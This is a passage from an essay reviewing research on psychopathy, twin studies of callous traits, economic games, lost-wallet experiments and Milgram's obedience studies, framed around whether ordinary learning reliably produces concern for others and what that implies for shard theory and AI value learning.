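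Some cut-offs determine the prevalence in advance. The study that reported 21% defined psychopathy as a score at least 1.5 standard deviations above average. Sanz-García and colleagues point out that such a rule classifies about 6.7% of any normally distributed population as psychopaths. Because the rule compares people only with each other, it would do this even if everyone in the population had few psychopathic traits.

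A fixed cut-off avoids this problem, but it makes the rate sensitive to small changes in the average. Suppose 1.2% of people score above the cut-off, and the average psychopathy score then rises by 0.3 standard deviations, a change that would be hard to notice in most people. The cut-off would now be 1.96 standard deviations above the average, and 2.5% of people would score above it, about double the original share.

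These estimates of psychopathy are all consistent with Noosphere89's claim that almost everyone has empathy for friends and acquaintances, because even the pooled estimate of 4.5% leaves more than 95% of adults below the cutoff. On a continuum, though, people just below the cutoff barely differ from those just above it. If lack of concern also varies gradually, there is no natural point at which the process that produces caring adults has failed, so someone has to decide how little concern counts as failure.

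### How much violence comes from a few people

Even rare failures can do a lot of damage if they are bad enough. *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) linked national registers for 2.39 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980 and counted their convictions for violent crime from 1973 to 2004. Only 3.9% had any. The 1.0% with three or more convictions accounted for 63.2% of all the convictions, and the 0.1% with at least eleven accounted for almost 20%.

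Violent convictions were more concentrated among repeat offenders than chance can explain. The cohort had 234,383 violent convictions, or about 0.098 per person. If these had been distributed at random, around 350 people would have had three or more, but 24,342 did. The share of people convicted again also rose with each conviction, from 44% after the first to 59% after the second and 68% after the third.

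Falk and colleagues calculate that ending every violent career after the third conviction would have prevented 53% of convictions. This appears to be an error, since the 53% includes the first three convictions of everyone who went on to a fourth. Without those, the figure is about 32%, which is still a large share to come from 0.7% of the population.

Falk and colleagues did not measure psychopathy, so their study does not show whether the persistent 1% in Sweden resemble the 1.2% who count as psychopaths on Hare's checklists. About 10% of the persistent offenders had a hospital diagnosis of any personality disorder, against 0.4% of people without violent convictions. About 35% of the persistent offenders had a hospital diagnosis of a drug or alcohol disorder. Both figures for the offenders are probably too low because they leave out people treated outside hospital. The analysis omitted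 income and social class, so it cannot show how much of the violence came from callousness and how much from addiction or hardship.

*Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (2026), a review, reports that people with psychopathy made up 0.7% of the population of Great Britain but accounted for 17.5% of violent incidents over five years, 25 times their share of the population. People below the cut-off for psychopathy still committed more than 80% of the violence. Because the group with psychopathy is so small, a few unusually violent people could change the 17.5% estimate substantially.

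Psychopathy helps predict who will be violent. The same review describes a study of psychiatric patients in which 50% of those with psychopathy committed a violent act within a year, compared with 22% of the others. Even in this atypical sample, half of those with psychopathy did not commit a violent act that year. Most offenders are not psychopaths either; the charity Psychopathy Is (2023) estimates that about 16% of men in the American criminal justice system have high levels of psychopathy.

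Convictions are also an incomplete measure of harm. The Swedish count leaves out sexual offences, anything done before the age of 15 and every crime that did not lead to a conviction. It also leaves out legal harm, such as violence that the law permits or a man draining his mother's savings without breaking the law. According to the 2026 review, many people with psychopathic traits seldom encounter the justice system, and some live within conventional society for years while harming the people around them.

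Crime records may even measure the wrong trait. In their American sample, Berluti and colleagues found that disinhibition and boldness were associated with criminal behaviour, but meanness, the score closest to a lack of concern for others, was not. The sample was small, and other studies may find otherwise. If the result holds, court records identify reckless people more reliably than callous ones, and someone who cares about nobody but has good self-control may never appear in them.

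## Why some people lack concern for others

Callous adults are stronger evidence that ordinary reward circuitry doesn't reliably produce concern for others if they were born with ordinary circuitry themselves. Nobody can yet directly measure the strength of a person's inborn rewards, so researchers have compared twins and tested how callous people respond to other people's fear and pain.

### What twins can show

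Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home at the same time, so if identical twins resemble each other more closely in some trait, genes are the likely reason. Behaviour geneticists divide the variation in a trait into A, the share due to genes, C, the share due to surroundings that make twins alike, and E, the share due to everything that makes them differ, from separate friends to mistakes on the questionnaire. The shares add up to 1, and the correlations between twins are:

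r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = A/2 + C

Subtracting the equation for fraternal twins from the one for identical twins and doubling the result gives A = 2 × (r(identical) − r(fraternal)). E is whatever identical twins don't share, which is 1 − r(identical).

The method assumes that people treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins in any way that affects the trait. If teachers confuse two identical boys and give both the same bad reputation, the calculation attributes some of the teachers' influence to genes. The calculation is also misleading when a gene matters only in certain homes. Suppose a gene makes children callous if their parents beat them and otherwise has no effect. Identical twins share both the gene and the home, so the effect looks purely genetic. Sasha Gusev, a critic of twin studies, makes this point in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*,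 a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

Heritability is also different from innateness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* stresses. Genes give nearly everyone two legs, but the number of legs has low heritability because most people with fewer lost one to accident or disease. Twin studies can likewise help explain why one child cares less than another, but not where caring comes from. Smiles and voices at home could be essential for babies to develop concern for others, but if almost every home provides them, C, the share of variation attributed to shared environment, would still be close to zero.

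### Callousness in children

Most of this research concerns callous-unemotional traits: low empathy, lack of remorse and shallow feeling, which in some children precede adult psychopathy. *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits* (Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,196 American twins aged 6 to 11 from neighbourhoods with above-average poverty, and 13,486 seven-year-old twins from England and Wales. Parents, nearly always mothers, rated how strongly each child showed these traits.

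| | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | Genes (A) | Shared surroundings (C) | Individual surroundings and error (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.49 |
| England and Wales | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

The simple formula gives almost the same genetic shares, 0.52 and 0.56. When Tomlinson and colleagues left shared environment out of the British model, the genetic share rose to 0.67. Either way, growing up in the same family did little to make twins equally callous. This agrees with Byrnes's view that parents have less influence on character than most people think, at least across the range of homes in these samples.

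### One co-twin in five

Even with a genetic share of 0.67, many pairs of identical twins can turn out differently. The liability-threshold model gives an estimate of how many. It places everyone on a bell curve of liability to a condition and counts people above a cut-off as affected.

Suppose 1% of people are affected, which is near the lower estimates for psychopathy. The cut-off is then 2.33 standard deviations above the population average, and affected people average 2.67. If identical twins correlate at 0.65, as in the British sample, the co-twins of affected people average 0.65 × 2.67 = 1.73, with a standard deviation of about 0.79. The cut-off is (2.33 − 1.73) ÷ 0.79 = 0.76 of those standard deviations above the co-twins' average, so about 22% of co-twins are also affected.

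Roughly one in five identical co-twins of an affected person would also be affected. Using the American correlation of 0.46 lowers the estimate to 11%. For British fraternal twins, it is about 7.5%, still far above the 1% in the general population.

So in nearly four out of five of these identical pairs, the same genes and the same home would produce one twin who counts as a psychopath and one who doesn't. The twins in a pair may still differ in their reward circuitry, because genes don't specify every connection in a brain. A difficult birth, an infection or chance in early growth could leave one twin with weaker social rewards than the other, and a twin study would count that as E, along with the effects of bad company. If genes did fully determine the reward circuitry, all these pairs would be learning failures, since the same rewards would have led to both outcomes.

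The twins are also less different than they sound. A co-twin at the average of 1.73 is more callous than about 96% of people. Many of the "unaffected" twins would be cold people who scored just below the cut-off.

Measurement error makes identical twins look less alike than they are. If a fifth of the variation in scores were random error, the true correlation would be 0.65 ÷ 0.8 = 0.81, and 39% of co-twins would be affected. But each mother rated both of her twins and may have seen them as more alike than they were, which would have raised the measured correlation. The seven items on the British scale had an internal consistency of only 0.56, where 1 is perfect. A correlation of 0.65 between twins is surprisingly high for such a rough measure, and the way mothers rated their twins may partly explain it.

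Applying seven-year-olds' scores to a rare adult condition requires a bigger assumption. The heritability of callous-unemotional traits rises as children grow up, and the extreme end of the scale may not follow the same pattern as the middle. The one-in-five figure for adults is an estimate from these correlations, and nobody has counted it in real pairs of psychopaths.

### Anxious and unanxious callousness

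The psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman proposed in the 1940s that there were two kinds of psychopath. One of his patients, Sylvia Budd, stole, set fires and attacked animals and other children from an early age. Her mother had tried to abort her, sent her to a nursery at five weeks old and later saw her only two or three times a week. Karpman attributed Sylvia's behavior to rejection and inner conflict, and called her condition secondary psychopathy. He used the term primary psychopathy for patients whose callousness had no visible cause in their lives.

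Psychologists still use the distinction. *The Emotionally Sensitive Child-Adverse Parenting Experiences-Allostatic (Over)Load (ESCAPE-AL) Model* (Kimonis, 2023) describes people with the primary variant as having low or average anxiety and no marked history of childhood adversity, while those with the secondary variant are very anxious and have usually suffered a great deal. The two groups often score equally high on callousness. Prevalence estimates in antisocial populations range from 13% to 41% for the primary variant and from 4% to 30% for the secondary.

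Kimonis thinks secondary callousness begins in children who react intensely to small upsets and recover slowly. When their parents are frightening or neglectful, the parents cause stress and do nothing to relieve it. Over the years, this damages the children's stress response until they seem not to care. On this account, both the temperament and the maltreatment are necessary, which may be why parents maltreat an estimated 10% to 36% of children but only a small minority develop this profile.

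If this is right, primary callousness looks like a failure of reward design and secondary callousness more like a failure of learning, though neither description fits perfectly. The sensitive temperament is inborn, and damage to the stress system isn't quite the same as learning the wrong lesson.

Tomlinson and colleagues tested the idea by checking whether the influence of genes on callousness changes with a child's anxiety. In both countries, individual surroundings mattered more as anxiety rose. In the British model that left out shared upbringing, their estimates imply that genes explained about 87% of the variation in callousness among the least anxious children, but only 49% among children halfway up the anxiety scale.

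The genetic half of that result is shaky, because it reverses in a fuller model that also lets the influence of shared upbringing change with anxiety. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the reversal to unstable estimates and say the fuller model fits only slightly better. But it scores 131 points better on the index they use to compare models, and statisticians usually treat a gap of 10 as decisive. Humayun and colleagues had earlier analysed only the most callous 10% of children in the same British cohort. They estimated heritability at 0.75 in the less anxious group and 0.66 in the more anxious one, a difference that could be chance, since the more anxious group had just 119 children. The growing influence of individual surroundings is the safer finding, because it appeared in both countries and in both kinds of model. Neither sample had a measure of trauma, so what those surroundings were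 is unknown.

### Harsh parents

Parents who are harsh with a callous child may have caused the callousness, reacted to it or passed on the genes for it. In *Elucidating the role of negative parenting in the genetic v. environmental influences*, Dotterer, Vazquez and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these possibilities by studying 1,842 adult twins in Finland. The twins answered questions about their psychopathic traits and about how their parents had treated them before they were 16. Genes explained 28% to 36% of the variation in the traits, and shared upbringing explained at most 7%.

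Twins who remembered worse parenting were somewhat more manipulative, reckless and antisocial, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.23. Shared genes did not explain the link, which came mainly from experiences that differed between twins in the same family. But callousness, measured by statements such as "I never feel guilty over hurting others", was almost uncorrelated with remembered parenting (0.04 to 0.05). In this sample, harsh parenting seems to have affected people's behavior more than their concern for others.

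Adults' memories of childhood are a weak basis for that conclusion, and a manipulative person may have reasons to describe their parents as cruel. Studies of children have mixed results. In an adoption study by Hyde and colleagues that Dotterer's team reviews, warm parenting by adoptive mothers protected children who had inherited a risk of callousness from their biological mothers. Viding and colleagues followed twins from age 7 to 12 and found that, after accounting for each twin's initial callousness, the one who received harsher discipline did not become more callous than the other. Good parenting may protect some children at high genetic risk even if ordinary differences between parents matter little for most children.

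### Fear, pain and lost points

The two variants also differ in laboratory tests. In one experiment Kimonis reviews, boys in custody saw pairs of pictures, and then a dot appeared where one of the pictures had been. People respond faster to the dot if they were already paying attention to that spot. Boys with primary traits paid unusually little attention to pictures of people in distress, and less than boys with secondary traits did. In another test, a threatening picture heightened the startle reflex less in aggressive boys with primary traits than in aggressive boys with secondary traits.

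Brain imaging also suggests this, though few studies have compared the variants. Meffert and colleagues used fMRI to measure how young people's right amygdala, a region involved in learning what matters emotionally, responded to fearful faces. Among those with callous traits, the response was weak if they had suffered little maltreatment and strong if they had suffered a lot. Averaging the two groups could hide both effects.

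A weak amygdala response on a brain scan fits the idea that primary psychopaths get less of a signal from other people's distress. But Byrnes counts the amygdala as part of the learning subsystem, so the scan can't show whether the inborn signal was weak or the brain failed to learn from a normal one.

Experiments on punishment are ambiguous in the same way. In 2004, Blair and colleagues showed people eight numbers, ten times each. Pressing a key won points for four of the numbers and lost points for the others, with amounts from 1 to 2,000. Psychopaths learned to press for the winning numbers as well as other participants did, but they kept pressing for the losing ones, and larger losses did not deter them. They may have had trouble learning from the losses, or they may not have minded losing. Byrnes favours the second kind of explanation, and adds that some players may have cared more about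 having fun than about the score.

Psychopaths also seem able to work out what other people see or think. Drayton and colleagues (2018) asked 106 men in a high-security prison to count the dots visible in a room, either from their own position or from that of a figure standing in the room. Most people are slower to report what they see when the figure sees something different, because they take its viewpoint without meaning to. The more psychopathic men were less affected, but they had no special difficulty reporting the figure's view when asked. They may never have found other people's viewpoints rewarding enough to form the habit of taking them.

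### A weak signal

Byrnes proposes that the missing rewards are social ones that depend on arousal. In his model of the social circuit, arousal multiplies the reward a person gets from someone else's feelings. People whose bodies hardly react to anything would therefore get little from sympathy or approval, two of the four social rewards he describes in *Social drives 1*. They would still enjoy food as much as anyone, because arousal doesn't multiply hunger in the same way.

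Suppose someone could take £50 from a friend's coat, and the money is worth 0.5 to them. At normal arousal, the friend's distress would be worth −1, which outweighs the money. If arousal is only 0.4, the distress counts for −0.4, so taking the money has a net value of 0.1. The thief still dislikes upsetting the friend, but not enough to prevent the theft.

Byrnes thinks the theory also explains why some psychopaths so readily try to make others pity them. Most people find being pitied humiliating because they want others to admire them. Someone who cares little for approval can use pity to get what they want without feeling humiliated.

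Other evidence fits less well. If weak arousal reduces concern for others, it should also reduce the pleasure of seeing enemies suffer, because the same circuit produces both. But in questionnaires, people with more psychopathic traits reported enjoying callous treatment of others more and friendly company less. Byrnes suggests that a taste for dominance comes from a separate drive. That drive might remain strong, which could explain some of the cruelty. In a reaction-time task, people with more manipulative traits also responded relatively faster for social rewards than for money. The researchers speculated that such people particularly value admiration. This is nearly the opposite of what Byrnes predicts, unless they want admiration only for what it gets them.

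People with the secondary variant react strongly to distress, so their lack of concern needs a different explanation. Byrnes expects the temptation to look away from suffering to grow with the distress a person feels, so it may be unusually strong for them. A boy who is overwhelmed whenever his mother cries may learn to leave the room and later not to notice her crying, so too strong a signal could lead to much the same conduct as one that is too weak.

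### Heritable values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2022 that genetic evidence counts against shard theory as a whole. He took Pope and Turner to be saying that everyone starts with the same few crude rewards and that experience shapes everything else. But nearly every psychological trait that researchers can measure reliably is partly heritable, including political, religious and moral values. A 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 0.49 and usually little effect of shared family environment. Miller added that heritability often increases with age. Prosocial behaviour, for example, becomes more heritable between the ages of two and seven. He argued that heritability should instead fall if genes only set up the reward system before birth and experience shaped everything after that.

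Pope replied that he had never assumed the rewards were the same in everyone. Breeders could produce tame foxes from wild ones only because the foxes' inborn rewards varied, and he expects human rewards to vary too. Heritability that rises with age also fits his theory. An untrained AI agent acts at random, and its reward function influences its behaviour more as training goes on. Likewise, inborn rewards would have had more time to shape a seven-year-old's behaviour than a two-year-old's.

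This answers Miller's main objection, because a value can be both learned and heritable. Turner's example is mathematical skill, which is heritable although evolution is unlikely to have built a circuit for algebra. But the reply makes shard theory harder to test. Pope says the theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability and probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism. Twin studies therefore can't confirm the theory or provide much evidence against it.

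### Are psychopaths a counterexample?

If rewards can differ from person to person, a shard theorist can argue that psychopaths were born with weak versions of the rewards that produce concern for others. Psychopathy would then not show that ordinary rewards are unreliable, just as colour blindness does not show that ordinary eyes are. A psychopathy researcher interviewed in Big Think's *The neuroscience of extremes* goes further, arguing that the disorder is evidence that most people truly care about others, because if everyone were fundamentally selfish, there would be nothing for psychopaths to lack.

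The defence needs evidence of unusual rewards that doesn't come from the callous behaviour. Otherwise, no outcome could count against the theory. The attention and startle tests provide some such evidence for the primary variant. For the secondary variant, they suggest strong reactions to distress, so people with that variant are better candidates for a real counterexample.

Even if the defence succeeds, critics can reply that it makes good values look fragile. Psychopathic traits appear to vary continuously, and most behavioural traits depend on many genes with small effects, so a callous person's rewards may differ only modestly from their neighbour's. The fraternal twins also suggest fragility, since under the threshold model more than 90% of affected children's fraternal co-twins are unaffected, even though both twins got their genes from the same two parents. In the £50 example, changing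 one number was enough to make an honest friend steal.

The strength of this reply depends on what "modest" means, and nobody has measured how strong social rewards are in a way that would settle that. The genetic evidence is also partly reassuring. If rewards vary as much between people as Pope and Byrnes suppose, most of that variation must be harmless by the least demanding standard, because the large majority of adults still care about those close to them.

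Pope's plan for AI depends on how far that tolerance extends. He told AXRP that copying the process behind human values is like asking a painter to reproduce a painting by hand. A photograph would match the colours more exactly, but the painter is more likely to preserve things nobody thought to measure, such as the texture of the brushwork. The comparison works best if small errors in the process cause only small errors in the result. Human genes vary within a limited range, and a developer guessing at the brain's social rewards could easily land outside it.

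## How ordinary people treat strangers

Most adults care about those close to them, but many could still treat strangers badly. Economists have studied this for decades by giving people real money and letting them keep it or share it with someone they will never meet. Other researchers have recorded what people do when they don't know they are being studied.

### Giving money away

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one player, the dictator, $10 to divide with an anonymous second player, who has no say. A dictator who cares only about money keeps it all. One who gives away $3 goes home with $7 and gets nothing in return, not even thanks.

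*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of hundreds of these experiments and found that dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average. Few dictators gave close to that share. About 36% gave nothing, about 17% gave exactly half and about 5% gave everything.

In the dictator game, more than a third of the people given money share none of it with a stranger. It would be strange to count that as a failure, since people walk past strangers every day without giving them money and nobody thinks worse of them for it. Those who do share may be responding to the experiment, because a person who receives $10 and a form asking how much to pass on can guess that someone hopes to see a gift.

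Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis in 2014, and most of it held up. The exception was the effect of letting dictators also take money from the other player. Engel had found no significant difference, but Zhang and Ortmann found that this option clearly reduced giving. When dictators can take money, giving nothing looks fairly decent by comparison. That wouldn't matter to a dictator who simply wanted the other player to have $3, who would hand it over whatever else the rules allowed.

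### Paying into a common pot

The public goods game tests whether people will contribute to something that benefits the whole group. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025), a survey of 265 people in Hungary, describes a version with four players who have 10,000 forints each. Each player decides separately how much to put into a common account. The organiser doubles the total and divides it equally among the four, whether or not they contributed.

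If all four players put in their full 10,000 forints, the account doubles from 40,000 to 80,000 and each player ends up with 20,000. If one player keeps their money, the other three put in 30,000, which doubles to 60,000 and gives everyone 15,000, so the player who contributed nothing has 25,000. Each forint a player puts in returns only half a forint to that player, so a selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the others do. If all four players are selfish, each ends up with 10,000, half of what they would have had if everyone had contributed everything.

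In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 people how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and about a third were free riders, who never gave anything. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants. Conditional cooperators were again the largest group, at 62%, and free riding was common.

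"Conditional cooperator" is a broad label that includes people who always give a bit less than everyone else. By the usual definition, 80% of the Hungarians qualified, but only 43% matched the others exactly. When the researchers reclassified those who consistently gave less than the others, 24% counted as free riders of some kind. Only four people (1.5%) gave nearly everything regardless of what the others did, and each got at least one of the two comprehension questions about the game wrong. The money was imaginary and most respondents were students, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

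When a group plays repeatedly, small shortfalls add up, and cooperation can collapse even without free riders. If everyone gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall to about a third of their starting level after five rounds (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### Kindness to computers

Conditional cooperation, which looks like a sense of fairness, may partly come from confusion about the game. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports an experiment in which 845 people in Lausanne played the public goods game with three other people and also with three computers. The experimenters told them that the computers would contribute at random and that only the human player would earn anything. Even so, 83% contributed something when playing with the computers. They gave an average of 6.0 units out of 20, compared with 6.8 when playing with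 people.

Only 7% of players cooperated conditionally with people and gave the computers nothing. This test is too strict to estimate how many people care about fairness, since anyone who gave a computer a single unit failed it. The difference in average contributions is more informative, and playing with people who stood to benefit increased contributions by only 0.8 units, or 4% of what each player had.

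The researchers suspect that many players wrongly thought they would earn more by matching the others. But *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* cites an experiment in which telling people that contributing nothing would earn them the most did not reduce their contributions. That experiment was small and could have missed a moderate effect. People may also match others out of habit. Someone who has spent years buying rounds of drinks and splitting bills may match a computer's contributions without thinking. Shard theory would predict such habits, and they are useful to other people, but a habit that people follow just as readily with a random number generator is poor evidence of intrinsic concern.

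### Who is selfish every time?

Someone who keeps the money in one round of an economic game may share it in the next. To find people who never shared, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues studied 446 residents of fairly wealthy Tokyo suburbs over several rounds of economic games (*In Search of Homo economicus*, 2014). Of these residents, 31 (7%) always kept everything, and another 39 (9%) were nearly as selfish. The 31 tended to have high IQs and to think their decisions through, while the 39 made selfish choices on impulse.

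At 7% to 16%, persistently selfish people are much less common than people who give nothing in a single dictator game, but by most estimates several times more common than psychopaths. They are not necessarily callous, since someone who sees no reason to give an experimenter's money to a stranger may still sit up all night with a sick child.

Most people are neither reliably selfish nor reliably cooperative. In *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2022), Gächter, Lee and Sefton had 138 Americans play eight versions of a game in which one player chooses whether to cooperate and the other then responds. If both cooperate, each gets 500 points. If only the first player cooperates, the second gets more than 500 and the first gets much less. As second players, 13% never cooperated and 13% always repaid cooperation with cooperation. The other 74% changed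 their strategy at least once.

The changes followed a pattern. People cooperated more when defecting would do the other player more harm, and less when it would gain them more. A standard model of fairness explains this by assuming that people dislike being ahead of others. Let β be how much a player minds each point of advantage, T what they get by defecting, and S what that leaves the other player. They will cooperate if:

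β > (T − 500) ÷ (T − S)

In one version, defecting raised the second player's score from 500 to 600 and cut the first player's to 20, so cooperation required a β of only 0.17 (100 ÷ 580). In another, defecting raised the second player's score to 800 and left the first player with 180, so cooperation required a β of 0.48 (300 ÷ 620). Someone with a β of 0.3 would cooperate in the first game and defect in the second, even though they cared about the other player equally in both.

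Baader, Gächter and colleagues later had people play 64 such games and found that most players gave significant positive weight to the other player's earnings. Some concern for strangers seems common, at least in games, but for many people a moderate personal gain outweighs it.

### Preferring not to know

People who want a stranger to do well should want to know how their choices affect that stranger. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007) by having one player choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for the other player, or $5 each. About three-quarters chose $5 each.

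Another group of dictators chose between the same $6 and $5 for themselves, but didn't know which option was better for the other player. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% didn't. When taking the $6 left the other player with $1, only 38% of the dictators chose $5 each.

The dictators who didn't click got the extra dollar without having to see themselves as knowingly taking it at someone else's expense. The groups were small, with 19 dictators in the original version, but the result has held up in larger samples. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues pooled 22 studies with more than 6,000 participants. About 40% chose not to know, and giving people that option reduced generous choices by about 16 percentage points.

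Some people will even pay to avoid the decision. In an earlier study by Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes, about a third of dictators accepted $9 to leave a $10 game before the other player heard about it. If they had stayed, they could have kept all $10, or kept $9 and given the other player $1. When the other player would never learn of the game anyway, almost nobody paid to leave. The dictators who paid to leave seem to have cared more about what the stranger would think of them (approval, in Byrnes's terms) than about the stranger's welfare (sympathy).

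A substantial minority chose not to know, but most people in these experiments (60%) clicked to find out. Some of them may have just been curious, so 60% is an upper limit on how many were looking out for the other player.

### Higher stakes

Some critics object that the games behind all these results are too artificial to reveal much about character. The money is a windfall, the sums are small, and the other player is anonymous and has no obvious need. Critics disagree about which way this distorts the results. People might be kinder to someone in real trouble, or greedier when the sum would pay their rent.

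In most experiments that vary the stakes, each person sees only one amount, and the amount makes little difference. In *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016) instead gave each person a range of stakes. Across three experiments with 479 Tokyo residents and 162 students, people cooperated more when the stakes were low. Their cooperation depended on how large a sum was compared with the others on offer, rather than on its absolute size.

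This suggests that games with small stakes exaggerate how well people behave under serious temptation. The largest test of honesty with money outside the laboratory produced the opposite result.

### Lost wallets

For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each time, a research assistant told an employee at the counter of a bank, hotel, museum, post office or public office that they had found the wallet round the corner, then left in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a grocery list and business cards with the supposed owner's name and email address. Some also held local currency worth $13.45. The researchers waited up to 100 days for someone to email the owner.

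Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, some wallets held $94.15, and employees reported those at an even higher rate.

Most people don't expect this. The researchers asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to predict the results for the United States, and only 18% of the public and 29% of the economists predicted that the rate would rise with the money. The table shows the average predictions:

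| Money in the wallet | Wallets reported (US, Britain and Poland) | Public's prediction (US) | Economists' prediction (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

The money had the same effect whether or not there were witnesses or security cameras, so fear of getting caught doesn't explain the pattern. People also didn't expect a bigger reward for returning a wallet with more money in it. The wallets the researchers collected still held more than 98% of the money.

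Cohn and colleagues explain the result with two motives: concern for the owner, and reluctance to see oneself as a thief. In a simplified version of their model, an employee reports the wallet if:

a(m + k) + tm > m + e

Here m is the money in the wallet, k is what the key is worth to the owner and e is the effort of writing the email. The weight a is how much the employee cares about the owner's loss, and t is how much each dollar kept feels like theft. Suppose a is 0.3, t is 0.9, k is $20 and e is $8. With no money in the wallet, concern for the owner is worth $6, less than the $8 of effort, so the employee doesn't write the email. With $20 in it, the left side is 12 + 18 = 30 and the right side is 28, so the employee does.

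In this model, adding money makes people more honest only if a + t is greater than 1. Few people value a stranger's dollar as much as their own, so concern for the owner alone can't produce the effect. In surveys in the same three countries, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, which supports the rest of the explanation.

The key is valuable to the owner and useless to anyone else, so it is a cleaner test of concern for the owner. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money and a key than one with money alone. In the surveys, the key did not reliably make keeping the wallet feel more like theft. This is some of the best evidence that people care about a stranger's welfare for its own sake, though the effect is modest.

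An aversion to stealing may also explain why wallet studies and dictator games give opposite results. An employee who pockets the cash in someone's wallet breaks a rule that nearly every child learns, but keeping $10 in a dictator game isn't theft. The aversion protects strangers only from harms that look like stealing. Still, it looks like a learned norm that people hold strongly and obey when nobody is checking, which supports the view that the learning process works.

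The absolute rates are harder to interpret. Employees failed to report about half of the wallets with money, but some may have put the wallet in a drawer and waited for the owner to come back. They were also at work, where an employer might expect them to deal with lost property. Scientific American points out that the experiment can't show what passers-by do with a wallet they find in the street.

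Average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% across countries, and differences in wealth did not explain most of the gap. Customs about email may explain some of it. Rates also tended to be higher in countries with more inclusive political institutions and with moral norms that extend beyond one's own group. Unless inborn rewards differ greatly between countries, much of the gap must come from what people learn and the institutions they live under. That favours Byrnes's Story 2, at least for honesty towards strangers. Behaviour in economic games also varies widely between societies.

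The *World Happiness Report 2025* compares people's expectations about lost wallets with experiments like this one and concludes that strangers return wallets about twice as often as people expect. The predictions in the table are less pessimistic, since the public overestimated returns of empty wallets and underestimated only returns of full ones. Pessimism can also reduce cooperation, because a conditional cooperator who expects others to give little will also give little. A group of such people can confirm each other's low opinion of human nature even if none of them is a free rider.

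### Fights in the street

Bystanders often intervene in public conflicts, even though this is riskier than returning a wallet. *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), by Richard Philpot and colleagues, examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England. At least one bystander intervened in about 91% of them, for example by pulling an aggressor away, making calming gestures or comforting the victim. Someone was more likely to help when more people were present, although psychologists long taught that people in a crowd tend to stand by because each assumes that someone else will act. The rate of intervention was similar in all three cities, although Cape Town is far more violent than the other two.

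It is good news for victims that someone stepped in during 91% of conflicts, but this doesn't mean that 91% of people would step in. If 16 people are watching and each independently has a 14% chance of stepping in, the chance that at least one does is also about 91% (1 − 0.86¹⁶). A street can therefore be fairly safe even if most people on it would do nothing, as long as a few will act and the others don't stop them. It also isn't always clear from the footage whether the person who stepped in was a stranger or the victim's friend.

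## Cruelty by ordinary people in the laboratory

In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, tested what people do when someone in charge tells them to hurt a stranger. The employees who kept the money in the wallet study and the bystanders who ignored the fight in Amsterdam had no such instructions. Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment on 740 men and 40 women from the general public. Hundreds of them obeyed to the end, which is too many for unusual reward circuitry to explain, although he didn't measure anyone's. At the 1.2% rate that researchers find with Hare's checklists, about nine of the 780 would have been psychopaths.

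### The shock generator

Each volunteer arrived for what he thought was a study of memory and met an actor posing as a second volunteer. A rigged draw made the actor the "learner" and the real volunteer the "teacher". The experimenter wired up the learner in another room and sat the teacher at a shock generator with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Whenever the learner got a word pair wrong, the teacher had to press the next switch.

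The learner received no shocks, but in most versions he grunted, demanded at 150 volts to be let out, then screamed and finally fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter responded with up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on", and ended the session if the teacher still refused.

In the version Milgram published first, in which the learner didn't cry out, 26 of 40 men (65%) continued to 450 volts. Psychiatrists who read a description of the experiment had expected about one person in a thousand to do so. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 versions in which going to 450 volts meant obeying. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6%) obeyed, but the rate varied enormously from version to version.

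| Version | Reached 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switches while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
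| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

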